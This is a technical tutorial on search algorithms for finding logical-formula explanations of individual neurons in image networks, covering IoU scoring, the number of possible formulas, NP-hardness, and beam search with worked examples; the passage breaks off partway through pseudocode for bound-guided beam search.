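# Search algorithms for logical-formula explanations of neurons

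## What the search takes in and what it returns

A compositional explanation is a short logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that describes where a single neuron of a neural network is active. The formula combines concepts that people have labelled in a collection of images. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, look for such formulas because training produces only numbers, without any description of what each neuron does. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched each neuron with the one concept that fitted it best. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended this from single concepts to formulas.

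In this literature, a neuron is one channel of a convolutional layer or one unit of a fully connected layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image, so each channel produces a grid of numbers called an activation map. A unit of a fully connected layer produces a single number for the whole input.

The search takes a neuron, a list of concepts, a range of activations that counts as "firing", and a probing dataset. The probing dataset is a set of annotated inputs used to compare the neuron with the concepts, and it need not be the network's training data. The search returns the formula whose regions overlap most with the regions where the neuron fires, along with a score for the overlap. Even a thousand concepts yield far too many formulas to score them all, so the result depends on which formulas the algorithm tried.

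### From activations to a mask

The comparison needs a binary value at every position of the image, but a raw activation map has continuous values, and its grid is much coarser than that of the annotated images.

Bau and colleagues first convert each neuron's activations into a binary mask. For each neuron k, they run every image of the probing dataset through the network, pool the activations a_k from all positions of all images, and choose a threshold T_k that half of one percent of the activations exceed, so that P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005. (Some later papers call this the "top 0.005 percentile", which taken literally would be a hundred times stricter, but they mean the threshold defined by this equation.) They then enlarge the activation map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new position with a weighted average of the nearest grid values. The activation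 mask is 1 wherever the enlarged map reaches T_k and 0 everywhere else.

Because each neuron has its own threshold, neurons with small activations and neurons with large ones end up with masks of about the same total size. The mask's size can still vary from image to image. A neuron that fires on toilets may have no 1s in a hundred street scenes and a large patch of them in one bathroom.

Mu and Andreas instead enlarge the maps before computing the threshold from the enlarged values. Interpolation flattens peaks, so the two orders can give different masks. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a lighter version of the Network Dissection code, gives slightly different results from the original because it enlarges the maps with a faster function.

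The 0.5% figure is a convention. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses the top 1%, and for fully connected units in a language network, Mu and Andreas count any activation above zero as firing. More generally, the mask can mark any range of activations between a lower and an upper limit, including ranges that a clustering algorithm finds.

### Concept masks and the overlap score

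A concept mask is the same kind of object, built from annotations, with a 1 at each location where the concept is present and a 0 elsewhere. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) use "location" to mean a position in a particular image, so one mask covers the whole probing dataset.

Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections of annotated images into a dataset named Broden, with 1,197 concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) lists 584 object classes and 468 scene classes, but only 11 colours. The masks can overlap. For example, a black pixel on the front leg of a cat is labelled cat, leg and black. Scene labels such as "kitchen" cover the entire image, so they overlap with every other label in it.

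To compare a neuron with a concept, Bau and colleagues compute the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the set of locations in image x where the activation mask is 1, L(x) is the corresponding set for the concept, and the bars denote the number of locations in a set. The score is 1 if the two masks are identical and 0 if they never overlap. A concept's score falls when its mask misses locations where the neuron fires or covers locations where the neuron does not.

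IoU over a dataset is the total intersection across all images divided by the total union, so it is not an average of the scores for each image. If the masks have an intersection of 1 location and a union of 1 in one image, and an intersection of 10 and a union of 100 in another, the two image scores are 1 and 0.1, which average 0.55. The pooled IoU is 11/101, or about 0.11, because the image with the larger union counts for more.

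For each concept, Network Dissection sums only over images that have at least one label of the same category, because Broden's sources differ in what they annotate. If nobody outlined the objects in an image, the lack of a "lamp" label doesn't show that the image has no lamp.

In practice, IoU scores for neurons are low compared with those in object detection. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept once the IoU exceeds 0.04. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. Scores are low partly because a difference in size between the activation mask and the concept limits the IoU. If the mask covers 0.5% of all locations and the concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even when the neuron never fires outside the concept.

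Once the masks exist, Network Dissection computes the IoU between the neuron and every concept on the list, then reports the concept with the highest IoU. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) describes this as an exhaustive search. The result is exact, meaning that no concept on the list has a higher IoU.

### From concepts to formulas

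Even an exact search can return a poor description if every candidate is a single concept. Mu and Andreas examined the 512 neurons in the final convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network, after training it on scene recognition. For unit 106, the best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula scores 0.12, and a ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, scores 0.17. Mu and Andreas conclude that the neuron detects sports fields in general and that "bullring" was only the closest single concept available.

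Formulas join concepts with three connectives, each of which is an operation on masks, location by location:

- A OR B has a 1 wherever at least one of the two masks has a 1.
- A AND B has a 1 only where both masks have a 1.
- A AND NOT B has a 1 where A has a 1 and B has a 0.

The length of a formula is the number of concepts in it. OR can only enlarge the mask of A, whereas AND and AND NOT can only shrink it. None of the three puts a 1 at a location where both masks have a 0.

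Mu and Andreas illustrate the gain with their unit 483:

| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| water | 0.14 |
| river | 0.08 |
| blue | 0.006 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

Adding a concept with OR brings in i new locations where the neuron fires and e where it does not. The IoU rises exactly when i/e is greater than the IoU before the addition. For "water" the IoU is 0.14, so adding river regions raises it if they bring in more than about one firing location for every seven silent ones. Excluding a concept with AND NOT raises the IoU when the ratio of firing to silent locations removed is below the IoU before the cut, so excluding blue locations helps if it removes fewer than 0.15 firing locations for each silent one.

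A concept's score on its own can therefore be a poor guide to how useful it is in a formula. "Blue" scores 0.006 and "NOT blue" only 0.004, since "NOT blue" covers most of every image (a mask of all 1s would score 0.005 against the top 0.5% of activations). Yet the best of the five formulas uses "NOT blue".

The steps from 0.14 to 0.16 are small, and another figure in the same paper gives 0.13 for the same unit and formula, so the example is better as an illustration of the mechanism than as a measurement. Mu and Andreas's results for the whole layer are firmer. The mean IoU rises from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Some rise was bound to occur, because the single concepts remain among the candidates and the maximum over a larger set cannot be lower.

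### A six-location example

Real masks have millions of entries. La Rosa and Gilpin use an example with six locations and three concepts, which is small enough to check by hand. The searches in later sections can also run on it.

| Mask | Values at locations 1 to 6 | Locations in both masks | Locations in either mask | IoU with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | | | |
| c1 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 2 | 5 | 2/5 |
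| c2 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 2 | 4 | 2/4 |
| c3 | 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 2 | 5 | 2/5 |

The neuron fires at locations 1, 2 and 3. Concept c1 covers locations 1 and 2, but also 5 and 6, where the neuron is silent. The two masks share two locations and cover five between them, so c1 scores 2/5. Concept c2 also covers locations 1 and 2 but only one silent location, 4, so it scores 2/4. Concept c3 covers locations 1, 3, 5 and 6, so it scores 2/5. Network Dissection would return c2, which has the highest score.

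Although c1 and c3 tie, they are not interchangeable. Only c3 covers location 3, and no connective can produce a 1 from zeros, so any formula whose mask includes that location must contain c3.

Combining the masks of c1 and c2 gives 110111 for "c1 OR c2", 110000 for "c1 AND c2", and 000011 for "c1 AND NOT c2". The AND mask shares two locations with the neuron, and together they cover three, so "c1 AND c2" scores 2/3. This formula of length two beats Network Dissection's answer of 2/4, which is the best score for any single concept.

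### What the score depends on

The formula a search returns depends on the concept list, the probing dataset and the activation range. A formula described as the best explanation of a neuron is the best only for those three choices, so a fair comparison between search algorithms must use the same three.

Mu and Andreas point out that an explanation cannot include a feature missing from the annotated concept list. One of their neurons gets the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes sense only to someone who looks at the images and notices vertical rails, a feature not annotated in Broden. Bau and colleagues found the same limit when human raters judged Network Dissection's labels for the image network AlexNet. Among the neurons they considered interpretable, the raters accepted the label for 71% in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. Bau and colleagues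 attribute the lower figure to Broden having few low-level colours and textures. One remedy, used by La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, is to let the user name the concepts and have a segmentation model draw the masks for them.

Changing the probing dataset can change a neuron's explanation even when the network and the method stay the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene-recognition network, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal, both sources of Broden. Sixty neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k, with a score of 0.069, and "horse" on Pascal, with a score of 0.171. The label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off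 on the other, which suggests that most of these neurons were not simply responding to both concepts. The datasets' contents differ considerably (dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's), and Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data.

La Rosa and colleagues varied the activation threshold and found that the kinds of concept in the formulas changed with it. For one neuron, different activation ranges gave labels as different as windmill, closet and amusement park. The usual 0.5% mask includes only the strongest activations, so a formula that fits them well may describe little of what the neuron does the rest of the time.

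## Counting the formulas and the time to score them

An exact search over single concepts takes little computation because it needs only one IoU per concept. For formulas, the number of candidates depends on their maximum length and on which combinations the search allows.

### Two restrictions on the formulas

Mu and Andreas define formulas broadly: every concept is a formula, and any combination of formulas is another formula. Their search builds a narrower set. It begins with single concepts, lengthens a formula only by joining one more concept to it, and stops at a maximum length. Later work kept this practice. In the notation of La Rosa and colleagues, a formula has a left side, which is the formula so far, and a right side, which is always a single concept. La Rosa and Gilpin state the practice as two assumptions:

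- No concept appears twice in a formula.
- Concepts join one at a time on the right, so the brackets always nest to the left, as in ((A OR B) AND C) AND NOT D.

Some formulas fit the second rule once their terms are reordered. For example, Mu and Andreas label one unit of a language network with a formula that contains (NOT C) AND (A OR B). This part has the same mask as (A OR B) AND NOT C, which fits the rule.

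Other formulas can't be rewritten this way. For a neuron that fires on tables in dining rooms and on beds in bedrooms, the natural description is "(table AND dining room) OR (bed AND bedroom)", which has the form (A AND B) OR (C AND D). In any formula built one concept at a time, the last concept fixes the result for some locations. If it joins with OR, every location that has the concept gets a 1. If it joins with AND, every location without the concept gets a 0, and with AND NOT, every location that has it gets a 0. None of the four concepts here fixes the result in any of these ways. For example, a location with a bed gets a 1 in a bedroom and a 0 in a furniture shop, and a location with no bed can get a 1 if it has a table in a dining room. So adding the four concepts one at a time can't produce this formula, whatever the order.

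At length three, the rule already excludes C AND NOT (A AND B), which keeps C except where A and B occur together. C would have to come last, because only the absence of C settles the result by itself. The formula built from A and B would then have to give 1 where neither is present, but the connectives cannot make a 1 from two 0s.

Three different concepts give 32 formulas that differ in meaning when the brackets can go anywhere. A search that adds concepts one at a time reaches 23 of them. Of the nine it misses, three have the form C AND NOT (A AND B), and six have the form C AND NOT (A AND NOT B).

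Banning repeated concepts removes no useful masks up to length three, since any formula of that length with a repeat has either the same mask as a shorter formula or an empty mask. At length four, the ban does exclude some useful formulas. For example, ((C AND NOT A) OR B) AND C uses C twice and is equivalent to C AND NOT (A AND NOT B), one of the forms the search cannot otherwise reach.

These gaps matter most for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic. La Rosa and Gilpin expect that fully describing such neurons would require both longer formulas and relaxing the one-at-a-time rule. The slides for their 2026 conference talk list relaxing that rule as future work. For now, "the best formula" means the best one allowed by the length limit and the one-at-a-time rule.

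### How many formulas remain

Under the two rules, a formula of length k is an ordered choice of k different concepts with a connective in each of the k − 1 gaps. If the list has m concepts, there are m choices for the first, m − 1 for the second, and so on down to m − k + 1 for the last. Each gap has three possible connectives. Adding up the lengths from 1 to a maximum of n gives

number of formulas = Σₖ₌₁ⁿ 3ᵏ⁻¹ · m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1)

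The six-location example from the previous section has three concepts, so it has 3 formulas of length one, 3 · 3 · 2 = 18 of length two and 9 · 3 · 2 · 1 = 54 of length three. A reader can score all 75 by hand. The best formula is (c3 AND NOT c1) OR c2. Its mask, 111100, covers all three firing locations and one silent location, so its IoU is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for "c1 AND c2".

Real concept lists are much longer. La Rosa and Gilpin test their search on three datasets: Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes; an extended version of ADE20K; and Broden, for which they count 1,198 concepts. With a maximum length of three, the formula gives these totals:

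| Dataset | Concepts | Length 2 | Length 3 | All formulas up to length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | 1,800 | 124,200 | 126,025 |
| ADE20K, extended | 847 | 2.1 million | 5.45 billion | 5.45 billion |
| Broden | 1,198 | 4.3 million | 15.4 billion | 15.4 billion |

Allowing one more concept per formula multiplies the number of formulas by roughly 3m, where m is the number of concepts in the list. The count therefore grows exponentially with the maximum length, and nearly all the formulas have that length. At a fixed maximum length, the count grows only as a power of m. With formulas of up to three concepts, doubling m makes the count about eight times as large.

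Mu and Andreas allow up to ten concepts per formula, drawn from a list of 1,105. That makes about 5 × 10³⁴ formulas. At a billion formulas per second, scoring them all would take more than 10¹⁸ years.

Many of these formulas are duplicates. The count includes both A OR B and B OR A, though they have the same mask. Any three concepts yield 54 formulas of length three, but these have only the 23 different meanings mentioned above. Removing every duplicate of this kind would cut Broden's total from 15.4 billion to about 6.6 billion, but the problem would still be about as hard.

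La Rosa and Gilpin avoid many of the duplicates by numbering the concepts. When the same connective occurs twice in a row, their search adds only concepts with a higher number than the one before. After "3 OR 15" it can add "OR 18" but not "OR 7", because it generates that combination elsewhere as "(3 OR 7) OR 15". The rule doesn't remove duplicates that mix connectives, such as (A AND NOT B) AND C and (A AND C) AND NOT B.

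The annotations can make many more formulas produce the same mask. In Cityscapes no two concepts share a location, so A AND B is always empty and A AND NOT B is the same as A. Every non-empty mask is a union of one, two or three concepts, and 126,025 formulas produce only 2,625 different masks. The extended ADE20K has no overlaps either, and its 5.45 billion formulas produce about 101 million different masks. Broden's concepts often overlap, so the same reduction is not guaranteed there.

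### From a count to a running time

La Rosa and Gilpin say in their slides that scoring every formula would take about 400 million hours, and that their optimal search reduces this to an hour and a half. The first figure is almost certainly too high. It works out to more than 90 seconds for each of Broden's 15.4 billion formulas, but in their own measurements, scoring one takes a fraction of a second.

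The figure of 400 million hours may come from mistakenly multiplying the number of comparisons by the time it takes to score a whole formula. In the paper, La Rosa and Gilpin write that exhaustive search would need 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, where an operation compares a single pair of mask values and each formula takes many thousands of operations. Dividing 400 million hours by 2.8 × 10¹⁴ gives about 0.005 seconds per operation. That is far too long for one comparison, but it is close to the time a whole formula takes on Cityscapes, the dataset with the fewest concepts.

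La Rosa and Gilpin's timings of plain beam search, which scores every candidate exactly, allow a better estimate. On Broden, it took 5,929 seconds per neuron to score 53,775 formulas, or 0.11 seconds per formula. At that rate, scoring all 15.4 billion would take about 54 years for one neuron. On the extended ADE20K, it took 0.012 seconds per formula, so scoring them all would take about two years. On Cityscapes, it took 0.004 seconds per formula, which gives a total of eight minutes. These totals are extrapolated from the published timings and do not appear in the paper.

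The measurements come from a single graphics card running one process at a time, but exhaustive scoring is easy to divide among machines. A thousand such cards would score Broden's length-three formulas in about three weeks. A formula's mask is also the same for every neuron, so a program could build it once and compare it with every neuron in a layer. Exhaustive search is therefore possible at length three, though it takes a great deal of computing. Adding a fourth concept multiplies the work by about 3,600 and raises the time on one card from 54 years to roughly 190,000.

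The corrected baseline gives the optimal search a smaller speed-up, but the case for it is unchanged because it still cuts the time from 54 years to an hour and a half, which is about 300,000 times faster.

### Whether a fast exact method could exist

A problem can be easy to solve even when the search space is large. Navigation software quickly finds the shortest route between two cities, even though a road map contains an enormous number of routes. So there might be a method that always finds the best formula without examining much of the space.

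For formulas of unlimited length, almost certainly no method can always find the best formula in polynomial time (time bounded by some fixed power of the input's size), because the problem includes max k-cover as a special case. In max k-cover, the input is a collection of sets and a number k, and the task is to choose k of the sets so that their union is as large as possible. Feige notes in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* that this problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give polynomial-time methods for a huge class of problems for which nobody knows one.

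Any max k-cover problem can be rewritten as a search for a neuron's best formula. Each element of the sets becomes a location where the neuron fires, and each set becomes a concept that covers exactly its elements. No concept covers a location where the neuron doesn't fire, so the union of the neuron's mask and a formula's mask is always the neuron's mask, and the IoU is the share of firing locations that the formula covers. Joining k concepts with OR covers the union of their sets. Using AND or AND NOT instead cannot cover more, since no formula covers a location that all its concepts miss. The highest-scoring formula of length k therefore solves max k-cover, and a method that found it quickly on every input would also solve max k-cover quickly.

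It makes no difference that neurons in practice fire at only 0.5% of locations. Adding any number of locations where the neuron doesn't fire and no concept is present leaves every IoU unchanged, because those locations are in neither mask.

*Interactive Data Exploration with Smart Drill-Down* (2014) uses a similar argument for the related problem of choosing the k rules that best summarise a table. In its proof, the table has a row for each element and a column for each set, so the score of a list of rules is again the size of a union.

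Finding a nearly optimal formula is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for max k-cover can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the largest possible coverage, and by the construction above, the same limit applies to IoU. A greedy method that always adds the set with the most uncovered elements achieves this limit for max k-cover, but the proof assumes that adding a set never lowers the score. Adding a concept can lower IoU by bringing in silent locations, so the guarantee doesn't extend to neurons in general.

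The hardness result has two limits. It applies when the maximum length can grow with the input. If the maximum stays at three, the number of formulas is bounded by a multiple of m³, so even brute force runs in polynomial time, and the obstacle is the 54 years rather than anything in complexity theory. The result also depends on concepts that overlap. Without overlaps, only OR is useful, and a selection of concepts scores

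IoU = Σi / (|N| + Σe)

where |N| is the number of locations at which the neuron fires, and i and e are the numbers of firing and silent locations that each selected concept covers. A selection reaches a target score t exactly when the sum of i − t·e over its concepts is at least t·|N|. The best selection for a given target therefore consists of the n concepts with the largest values of i − t·e, leaving out any that are negative. A program can find them by sorting the list, raise the target if the selection reaches it, lower it if not, and close in on the maximum within a few dozen rounds. For the extended ADE20K, that means sorting 847 numbers a few dozen times instead of scoring 5.45 billion formulas.

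## Running a beam search

Sorting is not enough for a dataset like Broden, where concepts overlap and formulas can be improved with AND and AND NOT. The usual method is beam search, which builds formulas one concept at a time and keeps only the best b formulas at each length, where b is the beam size. Beam search does not guarantee finding the best formula, but the computation stays manageable even for formulas of ten concepts.

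### The algorithm

Mu and Andreas start from the output of Network Dissection, an IoU for every single concept, and keep the b concepts with the highest scores. These form the first beam. The search then expands each formula in the beam, which means joining it to one more concept in every possible way, and computes the true IoU of every result. The b best new formulas become the next beam, and the process repeats up to the maximum length n. In pseudocode:

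```
for each concept c:
    score(c) = IoU(neuron mask, mask of c)
beam = the b concepts with the highest scores
best = the highest-scoring concept

for length = 2 to n:
    candidates = empty list
    for each formula F in beam:
        for each concept c not in F:
            for each op in {OR, AND, AND NOT}:
                G = F op c
                mask of G = (mask of F) op (mask of c)
                score(G) = IoU(neuron mask, mask of G)
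                add G to candidates
    beam = the b candidates with the highest scores
    best = the highest-scoring formula among best and beam

return best
```

This is standard beam search. An implementation can store the masks of the b formulas in the beam, so adding a concept to a formula takes one logical operation per location, regardless of the formula's length.

The beam restricts only the left side of a formula. At every length, the search tries every concept on the right side, including concepts that scored badly on their own. "Blue", with an IoU of 0.006, is very unlikely to be among a neuron's ten best concepts, but the search can still find "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" if "water OR river" is in the beam.

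Implementations differ in whether formulas from earlier steps can stay in the beam. Mu and Andreas keep only new formulas at each step. In La Rosa and Gilpin's pseudocode for a faster beam search, formulas already in the beam compete with the new ones for the b places, so a strong short formula can keep a place that would otherwise go to a longer one.

### What it costs

Let m be the number of concepts. A formula that already contains k concepts can take any of the other m − k, with any of three connectives, so expanding it produces 3(m − k) new formulas. With b formulas in the beam, adding one concept takes 3b(m − k) exact scorings. This is roughly 3bm, since k is tiny compared with m. Including the first pass over single concepts, a search up to length n needs

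exact scorings = m + 3b · Σₖ₌₁ⁿ⁻¹ (m − k) ≈ m + 3b(n − 1)m

According to La Rosa and colleagues, a beam search takes at least as much computation as (n − 1) × b runs of Network Dissection. With the three connectives, it takes about 3(n − 1)b runs, plus the first one.

The work in beam search grows in proportion to the number of candidate concepts, m, and the beam size. Allowing one more concept per formula adds about the same amount of work each time, whereas in exhaustive search it multiplies the work by about 3m. With Mu and Andreas's concept list, a beam of ten and up to ten concepts per formula, beam search scores about 298,000 of the 5 × 10³⁴ possible formulas.

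La Rosa and Gilpin's published count for Broden is higher than the expression above predicts. With 1,198 concepts, a beam of five and a maximum length of three, the search should expand five concepts and then five formulas of length two, for a total of ten expansions and about 37,000 scorings. They report 15 expansions and 53,775 scorings. These two figures are consistent with each other (15 × 3 × 1,195 = 53,775), so the five extra expansions remain to be explained.

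A possible answer is that the search expands the beam n times, as the paper's text says, and not n − 1 times, as in its pseudocode. Three rounds of five expansions make 15. If 1,197 of the concepts take part, three rounds produce 15 × (1,196 + 1,195 + 1,194) formulas, which is exactly 53,775. The same calculation with 846 of the 847 concepts in the extended ADE20K gives 37,980, against a reported average of 37,979. The calculation doesn't match the Cityscapes figure, since 24 of the 25 concepts would give 990 and the reported average is 716. It is also unclear what a third round would do in a search that stops at three concepts. The comparison between methods is unaffected on the two larger datasets for this network, since all the beam searches there make 15 expansions.

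In an earlier measurement, La Rosa and colleagues ran plain beam search on 100 neurons of a ResNet-18 with concepts from ADE20K, and counted an average of 39,656 exact scorings per neuron, with a standard deviation of 12,659. The algorithm as written does the same number of scorings for every neuron, so this wide spread suggests that the program skipped some concepts for some neurons, perhaps concepts that never overlap with the neuron's mask. Skipping those would be risky, because a concept that is present only where the neuron is inactive is ideal to exclude with AND NOT.

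Even with fewer formulas to score, the search takes a long time. La Rosa and colleagues report more than an hour per neuron. On Broden, La Rosa and Gilpin report an average of 5,929 seconds per neuron for ResNet-18 and about 6,600 for two other image networks, AlexNet and DenseNet-161. At the ResNet-18 rate, one graphics card would take 35 days to process a layer of 512 neurons. Several cards can divide the work, since each neuron's search is independent. Almost all of the time goes into exact scoring, because the only other work is sorting some tens of thousands of numbers.

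### The six-location example

In the six-location example, the neuron's mask is 111000. Of the three concepts, c1 (110011) scores 2/5, c2 (110100) scores 2/4 and c3 (101011) scores 2/5.

A beam of size one keeps only c2. Joining each of c1 and c3 to c2 gives six formulas, of which "c1 AND c2" scores best at 2/3. Adding c3 to that formula with OR gives 3/5, and adding it with AND or AND NOT gives 1/3. None of these improves on 2/3, so the search returns "c1 AND c2" after scoring 12 of the 75 formulas.

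A beam of three keeps every concept, so it scores all 18 formulas of length two. Six of them only swap the order of another formula's concepts, which leaves 12:

| Formula | Mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| c1 AND c2 | 110000 | 2/3 |
| c1 OR c3 | 111011 | 3/5 |
| c2 OR c3 | 111111 | 1/2 |
| c1 OR c2 | 110111 | 1/3 |
| c2 AND c3 | 100000 | 1/3 |
| c1 AND NOT c3 | 010000 | 1/3 |
| c3 AND NOT c1 | 001000 | 1/3 |
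| c2 AND NOT c3 | 010100 | 1/4 |
| c1 AND c3 | 100011 | 1/5 |
| c3 AND NOT c2 | 001011 | 1/5 |
| c1 AND NOT c2 | 000011 | 0 |
| c2 AND NOT c1 | 000100 | 0 |

If the program removes the swapped copies, the top three rows form the next beam. Adding c3 to "c1 AND c2" reaches at most 3/5. Adding c2 to "c1 OR c3" reaches 2/3, but only by producing the mask 110000 again. Adding c1 to "c2 OR c3" reaches 1/2. The search has now scored 30 formulas and still returns "c1 AND c2".

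The pseudocode above does not remove duplicates, so "c1 AND c2" and "c2 AND c1" take two of the three places in the beam, and "c1 OR c3" takes the last. The result is the same, but the beam holds only two different masks.

With a beam width of two, c2 fills the first slot, and c1 and c3 tie for the second. Whichever of the two the program keeps, it ends with "c1 AND c2", which scores 2/3.

The best formula of length three is (c3 AND NOT c1) OR c2, which scores 3/4. No other formula of that length has the same mask, so the search can reach it only through "c3 AND NOT c1", which scores 1/3 and ties for fourth place in the table. A beam without copies needs at least four places to have a chance of keeping "c3 AND NOT c1" and seven to guarantee it. With copies, these numbers rise to seven and twelve.

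### How a good formula gets lost

"c3 AND NOT c1" has the mask 001000. It covers location 3, the only firing location that c2 misses, and no silent locations, so it is the best possible addition to c2. But the search can add only one concept at a time. To reach c2 OR (c3 AND NOT c1), it has to build the bracketed part first and then add c2, even though c2 is the best single concept. The search ranks "c3 AND NOT c1" as a complete explanation of the neuron and discards it before it can add c2.

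The same thing can happen with any formula that precisely describes a small part of a neuron's behaviour. If a formula covers a share s of the firing locations, its IoU cannot exceed s, even if it covers no silent locations. A precise formula for a tenth of the activation mask scores at most 0.1 and can lose its place in the beam to a loose formula for half of the mask. This probably matters most for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, since a good formula for such a neuron has to join several precise parts with OR.

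The search drops some formulas even earlier, without scoring them. On Broden, a search with a beam of five computes 17,955 exact scores at length two, where there are 4.3 million formulas. It scores "A AND B" if either A or B is among the five best concepts, but it scores "A AND NOT B" only if A is one of the five.

Beam search does well when every shortened version of the best formula is also a strong candidate. For "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the score rises with each added term, from 0.14 to 0.15 to 0.16. Beam search can also find formulas with the same shape as the one it misses in the six-location example. In the original experiment on ResNet-18, four neurons received the formula "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)". The search must have built "bed AND bedroom" first, so that part was among the ten best formulas of length two for each of the four neurons.

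Enlarging the beam is the obvious remedy, and it often helps, but a larger beam can also return a worse formula. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 locations and the list has five concepts:

| Concept | Firing locations covered | Silent locations covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 0.20 |
| B | 19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| C | 18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| D | 17, all inside C | 0 | 0.17 |
| X | 0 | the same 50 as A | 0 |

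A, B and C do not overlap. A beam of one keeps A, then "A OR B", which scores 0.33, then "(A OR B) AND NOT X", which scores 0.49. A beam of two keeps A and B. Its best formulas at length two are "B OR C" at 0.37 and "B OR D" at 0.36, which displace "A OR B". Its best formula at length three is then "(B OR C) OR A", which scores only 0.45. The larger beam does worse because it kept two nearly identical formulas and dropped "A OR B", the only one that X could have improved.

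This can't happen with a maximum length of two, where a larger beam only adds candidates. From length three on, a guarantee requires a beam large enough to keep every formula until the last step. For Broden at length three, that means keeping all 4.3 million formulas of length two, which makes the search exhaustive.

### Choosing the length and the beam size

Raising the maximum length is safer than enlarging the beam because it can never lower the score of the formula returned. A search up to ten concepts builds the same beams as a search up to three and then continues, so one run up to length ten also gives the best formula found at every shorter maximum.

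Mu and Andreas used this range of lengths, with a beam of ten, for the ResNet-18 layer whose mean IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. The rise was steady up to ten concepts. Beyond that they found diminishing returns, and they used length ten for the rest of their analysis of the image network. (In their language-inference experiment, scores were still rising past length 30.)

An earlier study found that few neurons detect more than ten different concepts, which may explain why the gains level off as formulas get longer. But the curve shows only the best formulas that beam search found at each length, and better ones may exist. If the search discards a useful part at length two, later gains can be small even when a much better long formula is available.

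Longer formulas were also more often unique to one neuron. At length one, only 42% of the labels belonged to a single neuron, and 15 neurons shared the label "pool table". At length three, 97% were unique, and at length ten all were. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that neurons are more specialised than single concepts suggest. But part of the effect comes from the number of possible formulas. With billions available, two neurons that behave almost alike can easily receive different ones, because a difference at a few locations is enough to change which concept comes third.

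Most later work stops at three concepts, which La Rosa and colleagues describe as common practice. Their averages suggest that formulas of this length capture much of the gain. For the same layer of ResNet-18, they report a mean IoU of 0.05 with single concepts and 0.08 with formulas of length three. These figures have only two decimals, so they show only roughly how much of the rise to 0.099 comes from the first two added concepts.

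The main argument for short formulas is that people have to read them. The ten-concept formula for the "bullring" neuron, for example, joins eight concepts with OR and excludes two more, and readers have to work out that it describes sports fields. La Rosa and Gilpin say the maximum length is typically between three and ten, and argue that longer explanations would not help users understand the neuron.

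Mu and Andreas use a beam size of ten, while La Rosa and Gilpin use five, which halves the computation. When the search reaches length three on Broden, either size keeps only a tiny fraction of the length-two formulas, so the choice mostly affects running time.

Even at length ten, the formulas leave much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas list noisy activations, mistakes by the neurons and concepts missing from Broden as possible reasons. Beam search is another possible reason, since La Rosa and Gilpin found that between 9% and 39% of its formulas for four image networks were not optimal.

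### The reviewers' objection

One of the four reviewers of Mu and Andreas's NeurIPS 2020 paper raised this problem before anyone had measured it. The reviewer objected that the heuristic search might miss better formulas, especially in language tasks. The reviewer also doubted that the results were reproducible, but the other three thought they were.

In their reply, Mu and Andreas accepted the first point. They wrote that the choice of concepts and connectives strongly influences what the method finds, and that beam search only approximates a full enumeration, which would be preferable but is intractable. They rejected the second point because they had tried to specify their inputs, concepts and models precisely. They also promised to publish their code, and did so in two repositories, one for the image experiments and one for the language experiments.

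Plain beam search is largely reproducible because it involves no random choices. Two programs with the same masks, the same b and n and the same rule for breaking ties return the same formula. A prose description is not quite enough to ensure this, because programs can differ in whether they remove duplicates, keep old formulas in the beam or skip some concepts. The released code specifies these details.

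A reproducible beam search can still return the same inferior formula every time, and in 2020 there was no practical way to find out how often this happened. Scoring every possible formula is still infeasible with ten concepts per formula, and even with three it would take decades of computing per neuron on Broden. Checking beam search therefore required a method that could rule out most formulas without scoring them.

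## Skipping formulas whose score cannot be high enough

A search can discard a formula without building its mask if a quick calculation shows that the formula's IoU is too low for the search to keep it. Suppose a beam search keeps five formulas at each length and has already found five that score at least 0.12. If the calculation shows that another formula of that length cannot score above 0.10, the search can skip computing its exact score.

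The result of such a calculation is an admissible bound if it is never below the formula's true IoU, even if it is far above it. A bound of 0.10 is harmless for a formula that scores 0.02, but it could make the search discard a good formula that scores 0.13.

### Beam search with a bound

Bound-guided beam search differs from plain beam search only in how it picks the next beam. It computes a bound for every candidate and sorts the candidates by bound, highest first. It then builds masks and computes exact scores in that order, stopping once it has at least b exact scores and the next bound is below the b-th best of them.

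```
for length = 2 to n:
    candidates = every (F op c) with F in beam, c not in F,
                 op in {OR, AND, AND NOT}
    sort candidates by bound, highest first
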